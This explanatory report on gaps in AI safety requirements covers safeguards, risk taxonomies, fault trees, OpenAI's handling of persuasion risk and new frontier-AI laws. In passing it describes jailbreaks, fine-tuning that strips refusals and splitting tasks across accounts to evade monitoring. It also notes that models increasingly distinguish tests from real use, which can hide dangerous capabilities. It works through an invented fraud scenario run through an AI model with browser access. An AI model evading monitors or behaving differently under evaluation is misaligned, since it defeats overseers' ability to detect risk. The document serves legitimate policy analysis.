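# Finding gaps in the safety requirements for AI models

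## What counts as a gap in safety requirements

At least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, and some of them want help doing harm. Developers build protective measures into and around their models, and companies, standards bodies and governments have written down obligations to do so. A gap in safety requirements is a risk that these obligations and measures, taken together, leave uncovered or cover too weakly. A new rule is only sometimes the right response. If a good rule exists but nobody enforces it, a second rule on the same subject will probably work no better.

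### Safeguards

A safeguard is a measure that makes harm from a model less likely or less severe. Developers often call this a "mitigation", as does the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, in its brief on biological misuse. Some definitions are narrower. *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), covers only technical interventions by developers. The broader definition is safer when looking for gaps, because some protections are outside the model. For example, a company that screens orders for synthetic DNA may stop a dangerous purchase regardless of which chatbot the buyer consulted. The essay *AI safety is not a model property* goes further and treats most misuse as a matter of what people do with an output, with a few exceptions such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

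*Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (August 2026), by Isabella Duan, Zaheed Kara and colleagues at the governance research group GovAI, distinguishes five practices that developers can carry out themselves, at three levels. Data filtering and post-training change the model. Monitoring and access control apply to its deployment. Pre-deployment evaluation belongs to governance because it informs the decision to release the model.

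Data filtering is the earliest safeguard. A model acquires its abilities from training data, so a developer can remove documents that would teach it, for example, how to make a pathogen more dangerous. Developers find these documents with keyword lists and classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories. In a June 2025 report on safeguards for the most capable models, the Frontier Model Forum describes three limits of filtering. The biology behind vaccines overlaps with the biology behind weapons, so a thorough filter would ruin the model for medicine. A model may also piece together the removed information from harmless sources, and a user can paste the missing material back in. Still, Kyle O'Brien, who studied filtering with colleagues at EleutherAI, UK AISI and Oxford, reports that even simple filtering seems to keep unsafe knowledge out, with limitations.

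Post-training shapes how the model responds once it has that knowledge. Developers train it on example refusals, or have people compare pairs of answers and reward the model for giving the kind they prefer. This leaves the underlying capability in place. According to the Frontier Model Forum, further training on a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo the refusals, and users get around them with "jailbreaks", prompts that rephrase a forbidden request or hide it in another context. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) points out a more basic problem, which is that a request's legitimacy depends on who is asking and why, and the only evidence of this in the conversation comes from the person asking.

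Monitoring means checking requests and answers while people use the model. Classifiers scan the text, and some developers add probes, simple detectors that measure the model's internal activity. People can review cases the software cannot settle. The developer can then block an answer, close the session or, in severe cases, alert the police. A patient attacker can split the task into innocent-looking steps or spread them over several accounts to avoid detection. Developers could make the detectors stricter, but they would then block more honest questions too.

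Access control lets a developer decide who may use which capabilities and what the model itself may connect to. It includes identity checks, tiers for vetted users and staged release. These measures can provide evidence about the user from outside the conversation, which post-training cannot. For example, a developer might give verified medical researchers a version with fewer restrictions on pathogens and keep the restrictions for everyone else. The drawbacks are some loss of privacy and inconvenience for researchers with good reasons to ask.

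Pre-deployment evaluation reduces risk only if the developer acts on the results, such as by delaying a release or adding a filter. It can also miss dangerous capabilities. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research synthesis with guidance from over 100 experts, warn that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release.

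Each kind of safeguard has a known way around it, so developers combine several, expecting another to hold if one fails. But these safeguards are less independent than they look. Monitoring and access control both depend on the developer running the model on its own computers, so neither works on a copy that someone else holds.

### Requirements

A safety requirement is a stated obligation to have a safeguard or to reach a safety result. For example, *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) reproduces Measure 5.1 of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires signatories to implement safety mitigations. Its examples are filtering training data, monitoring inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse, and opening access in stages. The obligation to implement mitigations is the requirement, and these examples are safeguards that a company might use to meet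 it.

A safeguard can exist without a requirement, and the reverse is also true. A developer may run an excellent filter that no rule requires, and may switch it off next month to save money. It may also have a duty for which it has no working safeguard. A safeguard without a stated requirement is also hard to judge, because nobody has settled what would count as failure. UK AISI therefore begins its five-step process for evaluating misuse safeguards by having developers state the requirements the safeguards should meet.

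Requirements come from company policies, standards and law. The most detailed company policies are frontier safety frameworks, in which a developer publishes how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, an organisation that evaluates such models. Standards and official guidelines are often voluntary, which means they bind only those who commit to them. Two voluntary examples are *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a draft from the American standards agency NIST, and the UK government's *Code of practice for the cyber security of AI*, which the government planned to submit to ETSI, a European standards body.

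Law binds everyone within its scope, and it can also give legal force to softer sources of requirements, such as a company's own promises. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, although each developer still chooses much of what it promises.

### Misuse and the risk that remains

Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. Misuse is the deliberate use of a model to cause harm, as when a fraudster has a chatbot write thousands of messages in the name of a bank. Bengio and colleagues call this malicious use and distinguish it from malfunction, in which a system fails to work as its developer or user intended. Safety requirements address both, but gaps in the requirements for misuse are especially dangerous because adversaries look for them too.

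A threat model describes who might cause a harm, by what steps and with what resources. In the bank fraud, three people with a stolen customer list and no technical training might use a chatbot to write the messages, send them out and empty the accounts of those who reply. Writing down the steps shows where a safeguard could interrupt them, and the bank, rather than the AI company, would be responsible for some of those safeguards.

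In red-teaming, people or programs act as adversaries to find failures before real adversaries do. Here the testers would play the three fraudsters and might claim to need the messages for staff training. A successful attack proves a weakness, but Bengio and colleagues caution that a red team's failure to find a risk does not mean the risk is low, particularly if the team had little time or limited access to the model.

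Residual risk is the risk that remains when all existing safeguards are in place. In the example, it is the chance that customers still lose money after the model has refused some requests, filters have caught others and the bank has blocked some of the payments. Residual risk is almost never zero, so whether it counts as a gap depends on a risk tolerance, the highest level of risk that a developer or a society has said it will accept. Bengio and colleagues observe that AI companies often set their tolerance implicitly, through policy and practice, which leaves outsiders to guess what it is.

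Marginal risk is the risk with the model available minus the risk without it. Fraudsters impersonated banks long before chatbots existed, so the marginal risk from one more model may be only a small part of a large residual risk of bank fraud. A rule for that model could then remove only that small part.

### Four kinds of gap

Gaps need different remedies depending on where the protection fails. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the risk would remain if every developer fully complied with every existing requirement.

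The simplest kind of gap is a missing requirement, where no rule names the risk. Existing company frameworks concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and highly autonomous AI. Bengio and colleagues note that unlawful surveillance and non-consensual intimate imagery receive less emphasis. For example, a stalker might use a model to reconstruct a stranger's daily movements from public posts. If no law, standard or company policy covers that use, developers have no duty to guard against it and regulators have nothing to enforce. A new requirement may be the only way to create that duty.

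One document's omission of a risk is weak evidence of a gap. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2025) pointed out that the NIST draft does not help developers prevent improper bias or unlawful discrimination, but called the limited scope understandable. Guidelines on misuse leave discrimination to other rules, so there is a gap only if those rules don't cover it either.

A reach gap is harder to spot, because the requirement exists and looks complete. It names the risk but does not cover some actor, stage or type of model. The standard example is open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to download and run. If a rule requires developers to monitor requests for help with biological weapons, it misses anyone who runs a downloaded copy at home, because the developer never receives those requests. *Artificial intelligence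 and biosecurity* (2026) points out that monitoring, revocation of access and output screening all assume that the developer still controls the deployment. A stronger monitoring rule would not close this gap, but a new requirement that applied before publication might, such as a duty to filter the training data or to test how easily someone can remove the model's refusals.

It is hard to establish how much open-weight developers already do. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) examined the documentation of such models and found little about most safeguards, and nothing about staged deployment in any technical report. Developers may use safeguards they don't document, but outsiders cannot rely on them. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a think tank's summary of the larger report, says that only 3% of 375 surveyed specialised biological tools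 have any safeguards. Many rules for frontier models may not cover these tools, which are built for narrow scientific tasks.

A requirement can also fail to cover a stage of development. Under the version of OpenAI's framework that METR quoted in December 2025, a model with "High" capability needs security controls during development, but it needs the full safeguards against misuse only before deployment. The framework requires safeguards during development, regardless of release plans, starting at the higher "Critical" level. Whether that leaves a gap depends on what else governs the use of a "High" model inside the company.

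A strength gap exists when a requirement applies to the right developer at the right time but the safeguard is too weak. For example, two companies could both promise to prevent their models from helping with chemical weapons, yet testers might defeat one company's safeguard within hours and make no headway against the other's. A new law that repeated the promise would not fix the weak safeguard. The first company needs a better one, and if its promise was so vague that the weak safeguard technically satisfied it, the remedy is a standard that sets a measurable level. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that some real safeguards resist attack while others fail quickly and cheaply, depending on the company and the type of risk, and it proposes a minimal standard in response. A malicious user whom one model turns away can try another, so weak safeguards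 at one company limit how much harm strong safeguards elsewhere can prevent.

The remaining kind is an enforcement gap, where a developer meets a requirement on paper and nobody checks. Suppose a company has committed to let outside experts attack its safeguards before every major release. It publishes one sentence confirming that they did, and no regulator or auditor sees the results. The commitment is sound and covers the right risk, but nobody with the power to act on the evidence has access to it. Bengio and colleagues find that external assessments of whether companies comply with their own frameworks remain limited, partly because little information is public and no standardised external audits exist. They also cite a study that found uneven fulfilment of earlier voluntary commitments. A duty to submit to an audit would be a new requirement, but it would add a check without changing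 the substance of the original commitment.

One case can involve several of these failures. An open-weight model that loses its refusals after brief retraining has a strength gap in its post-training and is also beyond the reach of any monitoring rule. Fixing one problem would not fix the other.

To find gaps, an analyst first lists the risks, so that the existing rules don't limit the search, and then compares the list with the requirements and safeguards that address each risk. This comparison reveals missing requirements and reach gaps. Documents cannot show whether a safeguard works, so the analyst next tests it by red-teaming, and then observes actual misuse and incidents, where people do things that no tester thought of. The analyst can then use the results to estimate the residual risk and decide whether it calls for a new requirement, a stronger safeguard, or better enforcement. If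 a new requirement is needed, the analyst writes one that someone can check.

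## Listing the risks to check for

A gap analysis will miss any risk that isn't on its list. An analyst who copies the list from a developer's own framework will probably conclude that the framework covers nearly everything, because the developer chose both the risks and the rules. The list therefore has to come from other sources. Published taxonomies cover risks that people have already described. Threat modelling breaks a broad risk, such as fraud, into testable steps, and an open-ended search may find risks that nobody has described.

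Each entry needs a written record, whatever its source. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) recommends a risk register that documents the scope and assumptions of the search, its methods and any later changes. An analyst can then tell later whether the team rejected a missing risk or never thought of it.

### Published taxonomies

A common place to start is MIT's AI Risk Repository, a taxonomy (a sorted list of risks) with 24 subdomains. Going through them takes little time and makes specialists look outside their own subject. A biologist, for example, has to consider privacy. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) says that a developer should drop a known risk from the list only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model, and should write down the justification.

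A second taxonomy is most useful when it divides the risks differently from the first. The European Union's code of practice groups systemic risks by kind of danger. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists its four categories as cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. *TASRA* (2023) instead sorts risks by accountability: whose actions lead to the harm, whether those actors are unified, and whether they act deliberately. It covers harm from many AI systems interacting in ways nobody anticipated, which an analyst using only the European list could easily overlook.

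Taxonomies have two main weaknesses. Ziosi and colleagues, drawing on work by Koessler and Schuett, warn that a taxonomy can give a misleading sense of completeness when little empirical data supports it. The entries are also broad. "Fraud" could mean a fake charity, a forged invoice or a phone call in a cloned voice, and a safeguard against one may do nothing about the others.

Some researchers have ranked the entries. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer in several rounds so they can reconsider their judgments. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks on the probability and severity of harm, among other things. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, they expected the most severe harms from dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics and weaponisation. The ranking is a reasonable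 guide to which risks to study first, but the lower-ranked risks still belong on the list, because a moderate risk that no rule covers may be a larger gap than a severe one that ten rules cover.

The analyst can reasonably stop reading taxonomies when a new one only renames risks already on the list and every deletion has a written reason. The list will then consist of broad headings, most of them still too vague to compare with a requirement.

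### Threat modelling

To make a heading specific, the analyst describes an actor and follows that actor to the harm. Suppose a man wants to steal from small firms by posing as one of their suppliers. He works alone and cannot program. He has an ordinary paid account with an AI assistant that can operate a web browser, an email address that resembles a real supplier's, and the use of a bank account in somebody else's name. His plan is to convince a firm's bookkeeper that the supplier has changed its bank details. This invented impersonation fraud has five steps:

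1. Choose targets. The assistant searches business directories for firms with fewer than 20 employees that name their suppliers online.
2. Gather information. It reads their websites and social media to find out who pays the bills and what the firm has bought recently.
3. Write messages. It drafts an email to each bookkeeper in the supplier's usual style.
4. Hold the conversation. When a bookkeeper asks a question, the assistant replies within minutes, and it can keep 40 of these exchanges going at once.
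5. Move the money. The firm pays, and the man transfers the money onwards before anyone notices, perhaps with the assistant filling in the bank's forms.

One man could not do all of this to 40 firms at once without an assistant. Writing out the steps also shows how different they look to the developer. Choosing targets and gathering information resemble a salesman's research, so a model that refused to help with them would turn away many honest users. The lie is in the messages and the conversation, but the assistant may have no way of knowing it is a lie. Moving the money depends mostly on banks.

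The browser also matters, because with a model that only produces text, the man would have to find the firms himself and paste every reply into his email. A test of how well the model writes wouldn't detect this difference. Ziosi and colleagues find that many companies' frameworks focus on what a model is capable of or inclined to do, and are less systematic about its affordances (roughly, what its setting allows it to do) and the context in which people use it. A good threat model therefore specifies the product and its tools as well as the underlying model.

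Its weakness is that it starts with an actor somebody imagined. If the fraudster were the supplier's own accounts clerk, he would already know the customers and could skip two steps. If the fraudster had instead broken into the supplier's mailbox, the bookkeeper would see a genuine address. Such variations are endless, so Campos and colleagues advise developers to prioritize the scenarios with the most severe and probable harms. An analyst can stop adding detail when each step is specific enough to test, and stop adding variations when new ones no longer change which safeguards would help.

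### Working backwards with a fault tree

Listing steps in order can hide the alternatives at each step. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation deal with this by drawing fault trees, which start from the failure and work backwards to the combinations of events that could cause it. An AND gate joins events that must all happen, and an OR gate joins events when any one of them is enough.

The failure at the top of the tree for the fraud is "a firm pays the impostor". In a simplified version, an AND gate below it joins two conditions: the man obtains a convincing message, and nobody at the firm calls the real supplier to check. An OR gate below the first condition joins the ways he might get the message. He might openly ask the assistant for a fraudulent email, or claim to be the supplier and ask for a polite notice of new bank details.

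Suppose the open request works 10% of the time and the disguised request 60%. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.9 × 0.4), or 64%. If nobody phones the supplier in half of the cases, the chance of a successful fraud is 0.64 × 0.5, or 32%. If the developer trains the model to refuse every open request, the chance of getting a message falls only to 60%, and the chance of a successful fraud to 30%. If the firms instead phoned the supplier nine times out of ten, the fraud would succeed about 6% of the time, with no change to the model.

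The numbers are invented, and real events are rarely independent. A filter that catches the open request may also catch some disguised ones. The tree is still useful because an analyst who had written only "the user asks for a scam email" would find plenty of rules that address it and might miss the disguised request, which matters far more here. A fuller tree would also have a branch for the man writing the email himself or using another company's model. Without that branch, the analyst would overestimate how much the assistant's refusals reduce the risk.

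Engineers often combine fault trees with event trees, which run forwards from a starting event. For example, one could start from the bookkeeper's payment and ask whether the bank delays it, whether the firm notices within a day and whether anyone can recover the money. Campos and colleagues recommend using this combination for AI and breaking each path into discrete, measurable steps. The events at the bottom of the fault tree then become entries on the list of risks.

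The method works best on systems with clear boundaries. A valve can fail in a few known ways, but users can ask a general-purpose model for almost anything. Ziosi and colleagues note that methods designed for bounded, deterministic systems can be less effective for frontier systems because of their complexity and non-linear interactions. A fault tree also leaves out any failure that nobody thought of.

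### Looking for risks nobody has named

To find failures nobody thought of, Campos and colleagues recommend open-ended red-teaming, in which testers explore a model without keeping to predefined categories of risk. They want both the developer's staff and outsiders to take part, with enough time, expertise and access to the model. In their example of what such work might find, analysts had assumed that a model would pose a biological weapons risk because of what it learned in training. Once models could take in very long documents, a user could supply the missing knowledge during the conversation. The risk assessment had to be revised because there was a new route to a familiar harm.

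Testers can prompt ideas for risks with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), one of the classical techniques that Ziosi and colleagues describe. A team takes each part of a process and applies guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less" to it. In the fraud example, "more" could mean targeting 50,000 firms instead of 40. "No" could mean that no person reads the replies, because the man has told the assistant to run everything by itself. "Less" could mean invoices of $40, which a busy bookkeeper may pay without looking. These small invoices are easy to overlook because people tend to picture fraud as one large theft. Telephoning the supplier, which worked well in the fault tree, would not stop them, because nobody telephones about $40.

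This kind of search has no natural end, so a practical rule is to stop when several rounds with different people have produced only variants of existing entries. The record should include how long those people searched and what expertise they had. The search should start again after a real incident or when the system changes, for instance when the assistant gains access to email or can remember earlier sessions.

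### Why risks drop off developers' lists

Developers can also find a risk, track it and later take it off the list. The clearest case is persuasion at OpenAI.

OpenAI (2023) made persuasion one of four tracked risks in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, alongside cybersecurity, CBRN threats and model autonomy. It graded each risk from low to critical. At the medium level of persuasion, a model could write as convincingly as a typical person, which OpenAI thought would significantly help ordinary scammers and spear phishers (fraudsters who tailor deceptive messages to a particular target). But the framework allowed the company to release models that scored medium or below once safeguards were in place. So a model's ability to give the kind of help the supplier fraud needs would not have stopped its release, even while persuasion was on the list.

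In April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced that version and dropped persuasion from the tracked risks. To qualify, a capability now had to create a risk that met five criteria:

- There is a plausible causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- OpenAI can measure capabilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
- The harm is severe, which means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
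- The outcome is new, in that nobody could achieve it at that scale or cost with the tools of, say, 2021.
- The harm is immediate or impossible to remedy.

OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit these criteria and that many of the problems it causes needed systemic or societal solutions. The company said it would deal with them through its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as influence operations.

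There are good arguments for this decision. A test before release can measure how convincing a model's essays are, but it is little help in predicting whether a government will run a thousand fake accounts or whether a social network will remove them. Monitoring how people use the product is more likely to catch such an operation. OpenAI also set the bar high on purpose, so that the most severe risks would get proportionate attention. Besides dropping persuasion, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities to a list of research topics, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

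Still, the argument from severity is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's earlier view. In 2023 it described critical persuasion as a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states, which sounds severe. Perhaps OpenAI had come to think that level was implausible or impossible to measure, but it did not say so in its explanation. The change also made the company's work on persuasion harder to check. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader societal and regulatory issue instead of a core category of risk. Society may well be the right place to solve the problem, but outsiders still cannot tell at what point OpenAI itself would act.

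In May 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* brought the subject back under the name "harmful manipulation", which includes influence operations and election interference. The company wrote the document to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory. It has set graded levels for the other three risks in the document but not for this one, and it still thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), however, includes harmful manipulation among its capability thresholds.

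Maynard (2026) argues in *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* that the category came back because of regulators, not because the risk suddenly rose. The evidence is fairly strong. Harmful manipulation is one of the four risks in the EU's code, OpenAI had signed the code, and it still uses its Preparedness Framework, which leaves out persuasion, for its own approach to the most serious risks.

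Maynard compared documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026, and found that the companies describe harmful manipulation fluently where the law requires it, but leave it out of most of the frameworks they write voluntarily. He uses the term "orphan risks" for important risks that companies' safety processes aren't organised to handle, and "safety differential" for the gap between the risks a company selects for itself and those that regulators select for it.

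He identifies four filters that determine which risks tend to remain in a company's own framework: measurability, severity, auditability and competitive cost. OpenAI's five criteria explicitly include measurability and severity. Auditability favours risks for which someone can check whether the company kept its promises. Competitive cost presumably makes a company less likely to include risks that it could reduce only by becoming less competitive, for example by making its assistant slower or more suspicious of customers. Companies are unlikely to write that filter down, so it is the hardest of the four to confirm.

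The paper is a preprint. Maynard rewrote it from a draft he had made with Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, which is one of the companies he compares. Published documents also show what companies decided but seldom how they argued about it internally, so the filters are best treated as a plausible explanation. They are still useful for finding gaps. An analyst can compare a company's voluntary framework with the one it wrote for regulators and note each risk that appears in only one of them. The analyst can then ask whether each missing risk is really small or just hard to measure, hard to audit or expensive to address.

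The supplier fraud would probably fail the severity filter. OpenAI's 2026 framework gives $1 billion in losses from a single incident as an example of severe harm. If each firm lost $8,000, the man would have to defraud 125,000 firms to reach that total, and each theft would be a separate incident. The definition of harmful manipulation doesn't mention fraud either. Nobody should expect a framework for catastrophic risks to cover fraud, but OpenAI may well address it in other policies, which the analyst has to check before calling it a gap.

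### Threats that nobody understands yet

Some critics think the frameworks have a deeper problem than any particular omission. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, an essay by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, compares AI development to crossing a minefield. A sensible person would avoid the mines they can detect, get better at detecting mines, and find some way to avoid the ones they cannot yet detect. The essay reviews five company frameworks dated between December 2023 and March 2025. It concludes that most try to avoid known dangers but do worse at improving detection, and that provision for undetected dangers is largely absent. The essay appeared in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group, but represents only its authors' views.

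Collman and colleagues' best example is again persuasion. Anthropic acknowledged that highly persuasive models could be dangerous but left them out of its commitments because it did not yet understand the capability well enough. In the same document, it promised to make a compelling case that no threat model outside its evaluations carried substantial risk. Collman and colleagues reply that a company needs evidence of low risk to make that case and cannot rely on its own ignorance. They want developers to estimate their total risk numerically, with an allowance for unidentified dangers, even if the first estimates are guesses.

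One reply is that a requirement has to cover something specific. OpenAI, for example, tracks a capability only if it can trace a path from that capability to harm and can measure the capability. These conditions exclude some real dangers, but they make it possible to say what the company has to do. If a law required developers to prevent unknown harms, engineers would not know what to build and inspectors could not tell whether they had built it.

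The reply holds for safeguards aimed at a particular threat, but it is a much weaker argument against requiring developers to look for new threats, because a search can be checked. In 2023, for example, OpenAI promised to continually look for unknown categories of catastrophic risk. An inspector could ask who took part, how long they had, what they found and what the company did about it. Some safeguards also give some protection against threats nobody has named in advance, such as releasing a model to a small group first and being able to withdraw it within hours.

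The demand for numbers is harder to meet. There is no obvious way to check an estimate of the risk from dangers nobody has identified, so such an estimate would be a poor basis for a legal limit. But publishing the estimate would show how much risk a developer believes it is taking, and critics could dispute it.

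## Comparing existing requirements with the list of risks

A coverage analysis compares each risk on the list with the requirements and safeguards that address it. It is usually a table with risks in the rows and rules or safeguards in the columns. An empty cell suggests a gap but doesn't prove one, because the protection may be somewhere the analyst has not looked. A filled cell can also mislead, since a document may name a risk without requiring anyone to address it.

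### How to make the comparison

The analyst first collects the laws, standards and company policies that apply to the models, and notes the version and legal status of each, because both change quickly. For example, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, and Anthropic released version 3 in February 2026. Bills that have not passed belong in a separate column because they do not yet protect anyone.

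Which documents count as commitments also matters. Stelling and colleagues, working at the research organisation SaferAI, left out research papers and model cards, the reports that developers publish about particular models. These may describe something a company did once, whereas a framework is a promise to keep doing it. For example, Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming in 2022, but outsiders can't tell from that whether it still does any.

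Next, the analyst records who must follow each requirement, at which stage and for which models. A duty on developers to watch for fraud and a duty on banks to delay suspicious payments both address the supplier fraud, but they apply to different companies at different times. It helps to separate training, testing, use by the developer's own staff, release and use by customers, because a rule that covers one of these stages can easily seem to cover them all. Recording who can check compliance and what happens after a breach will later help to identify enforcement gaps.

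The analyst can then score how widely and how thoroughly the documents cover each risk. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) uses a three-point scale. A document scores 1 if it doesn't mention the risk, 2 if it mentions the risk briefly without specific measures, and 3 if it sets out measures with clear procedures, which usually takes at least a paragraph. Breadth is the share of all documents that score 2 or 3. Depth is the share of the documents scoring 2 or 3 that score 3.

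In their collection of 684 American federal documents, 160 mention fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, and 62 of those cover it well. Breadth is therefore 23% and depth 39%. (These counts need some care, because an appendix to the study prints the definition of fraud beside the label for cyberattacks and weapons, and the other way round.)

Percentages suit a collection of hundreds of documents, but with only a dozen it is better to look for the strongest requirement. One binding duty with a clear test may protect people more than eleven passing mentions. Hung and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in their count, which gives a narrow document the same weight as a major executive action.

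The last step is to check general law, which may cover a risk without mentioning AI. Fraud committed with a chatbot is still a crime, even if no AI law mentions it. But criminal law mainly binds the fraudster, and it usually takes effect after the money is gone. The analyst should therefore ask whether general law also binds anyone who could prevent the harm, and whether it does so early enough. According to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (September 2026), the laws that could apply to AI in Britain do so mainly at deployment and leave responsibility with users instead of designers. Regulators there cannot test a system before its release or block it from being released.

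None of these steps can reveal a risk that has no row in the table. To find such risks, *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) also runs the comparison in the opposite direction. It takes the 12 risk areas in NIST's guidance on generative AI and looks for each one in its own taxonomy. Seven had direct coverage, four had partial coverage, and one, intellectual property, was missing. The paper reports this gap openly because a strained match would lead users to believe they had protection when they did not.

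### A matrix for the supplier fraud

The invented supplier fraud is small enough to work through by hand. In this matrix, "strong" means a safeguard would probably stop most attempts at that step, and "weak" means it would stop some. The ratings are judgements, and testing could show that they are wrong.

| Step in the fraud | Refusal training | Conversation classifiers | Account checks | Bank controls |
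|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose targets | None | None | Weak | None |
| Gather information | None | Weak | Weak | None |
| Write messages | Weak | Weak | Weak | None |
| Hold the conversation | Weak | Weak | Weak | None |
| Move the money | Weak | Weak | Weak | Strong |

Refusal training does nothing in the first two steps because they look like honest sales research. Later, it stops the man's open request for a fraudulent email but often misses the disguised one. A classifier has the same difficulty with the disguised request, since real suppliers also send notices of new bank details. Account checks may discourage him or help the police find him later, but they will not stop him if he pays for an ordinary account under his own name.

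The bank has better evidence because the man is using an account in somebody else's name. A bank that compares the intended payee's name with the name on the account can warn the bookkeeper before the payment goes out. Without this check, the matrix would have no "strong" entries.

No step before the payment has a strong safeguard. Refusal training, classifiers and account checks are all rated weak, and combining them does not make a strong safeguard here because they all struggle for the same reason. Nothing in a single conversation proves that the man is lying. His 40 conversations together are much more suspicious, because they show one user posing as 40 different suppliers that have all just moved to the same bank account. A program that compared conversations across the account could detect this, but the matrix has no column for such a program, and this is the gap most worth investigating.

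The matrix also leaves out the bookkeeper's phone call to the real supplier. In the fault tree, that call reduced the fraud far more than refusal training did. An analyst who included only the developer's safeguards would miss both the call and the bank, and might propose a rule for the model when a warning from the bank would work better.

Each model needs its own matrix. For a downloaded open-weight model, the columns for the developer's classifiers and account checks would be empty, but the bank's column would stay the same.

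For each safeguard, the analyst then checks whether any rule requires it. A keyword search is a poor way to do this. Searching company frameworks for "fraud" would find Meta's. Stelling and colleagues report that it lists widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams among the catastrophic outcomes Meta wants to prevent. One man stealing from 40 small firms would almost certainly not cause damage on that scale. If the analyst marks fraud as covered because the word appears, the table will not show the gap.

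### Where the new laws stop

Four sets of legal requirements for developers of the most capable models stand out in late 2026: the European Union's AI Act with its code of practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. A main difference to look for is how far each covers models that a company uses or tests only internally. Some incidents have started in test environments, so a law that applies only from release can take effect too late.

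The EU's Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. Providers can demonstrate compliance by signing the code, and signatories must then give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the code's criteria. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the Act's duties for "high-risk" systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so a coverage table that relied on those duties today would overstate current protection.

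Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Recital 97, which guides how courts read the Act but is not binding by itself, also describes an exception for a provider's own model when it is used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The code, however, calls on signatories to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, including during development. This helps most when a company intends to release the model. If the company keeps it for its own engineers, lawyers could argue over whether a model that helps to build the next commercial product is "essential" to that product.

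California deals with internal use more directly. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to explain in their published frameworks how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must also send summaries of those assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. But they don't have to publish a report on a new model until they make it available to third parties, so the public may learn little about a powerful model that stays inside the company.

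SB 53 also shows that a law can mention a type of harm and still exclude most cases of it. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that commits theft by false pretences without meaningful human oversight, which is close to what the man's assistant does when he leaves it running. But the theft must come from a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in damage, or kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. This threshold excludes the supplier fraud, as OpenAI's similar one did.

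Each developer chooses much of what it promises, so the wording matters. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, but that what counts as a violation is still unclear. A company that promised to delay a release would clearly break its promise by going ahead, but a regulator would have very little to enforce if the company had said only that it "may consider" a delay.

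New York and Illinois each need their own row. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists both states' laws alongside SB 53 as state legislation that is in force or due to take effect. New York's law applies from 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, April 2026). Its status in late 2026 is therefore "adopted", because companies do not have to comply with it yet.

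In those two rows, the entry on internal use should be "unverified", counting neither as protection nor as a gap, until someone has checked the enacted definitions. California's entry should not be copied there because the answer depends on the final wording of each law, especially on whether "deploy" includes use by the developer's own staff. Press summaries seldom settle this, and earlier versions of a bill can differ from the enacted law.

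Internal use deserves attention because outsiders know little about it. The Future of Life Institute found that, of the nine companies in its index, only OpenAI had disclosed how its external testing related to internal deployment. OpenAI indicated that outsiders finished their tests only after a period of broad use inside the company. A rule requiring external tests before public release would have allowed this.

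### What companies have promised

Laws such as SB 53 depend on company frameworks, so a weak framework can weaken the law. Stelling and colleagues examined the frameworks of 12 companies that had promised at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to publish one. They used 65 criteria derived from the risk management framework by Campos and colleagues. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. They scored each framework on each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (an exemplary commitment), and gave firm promises higher scores than discretionary ones.

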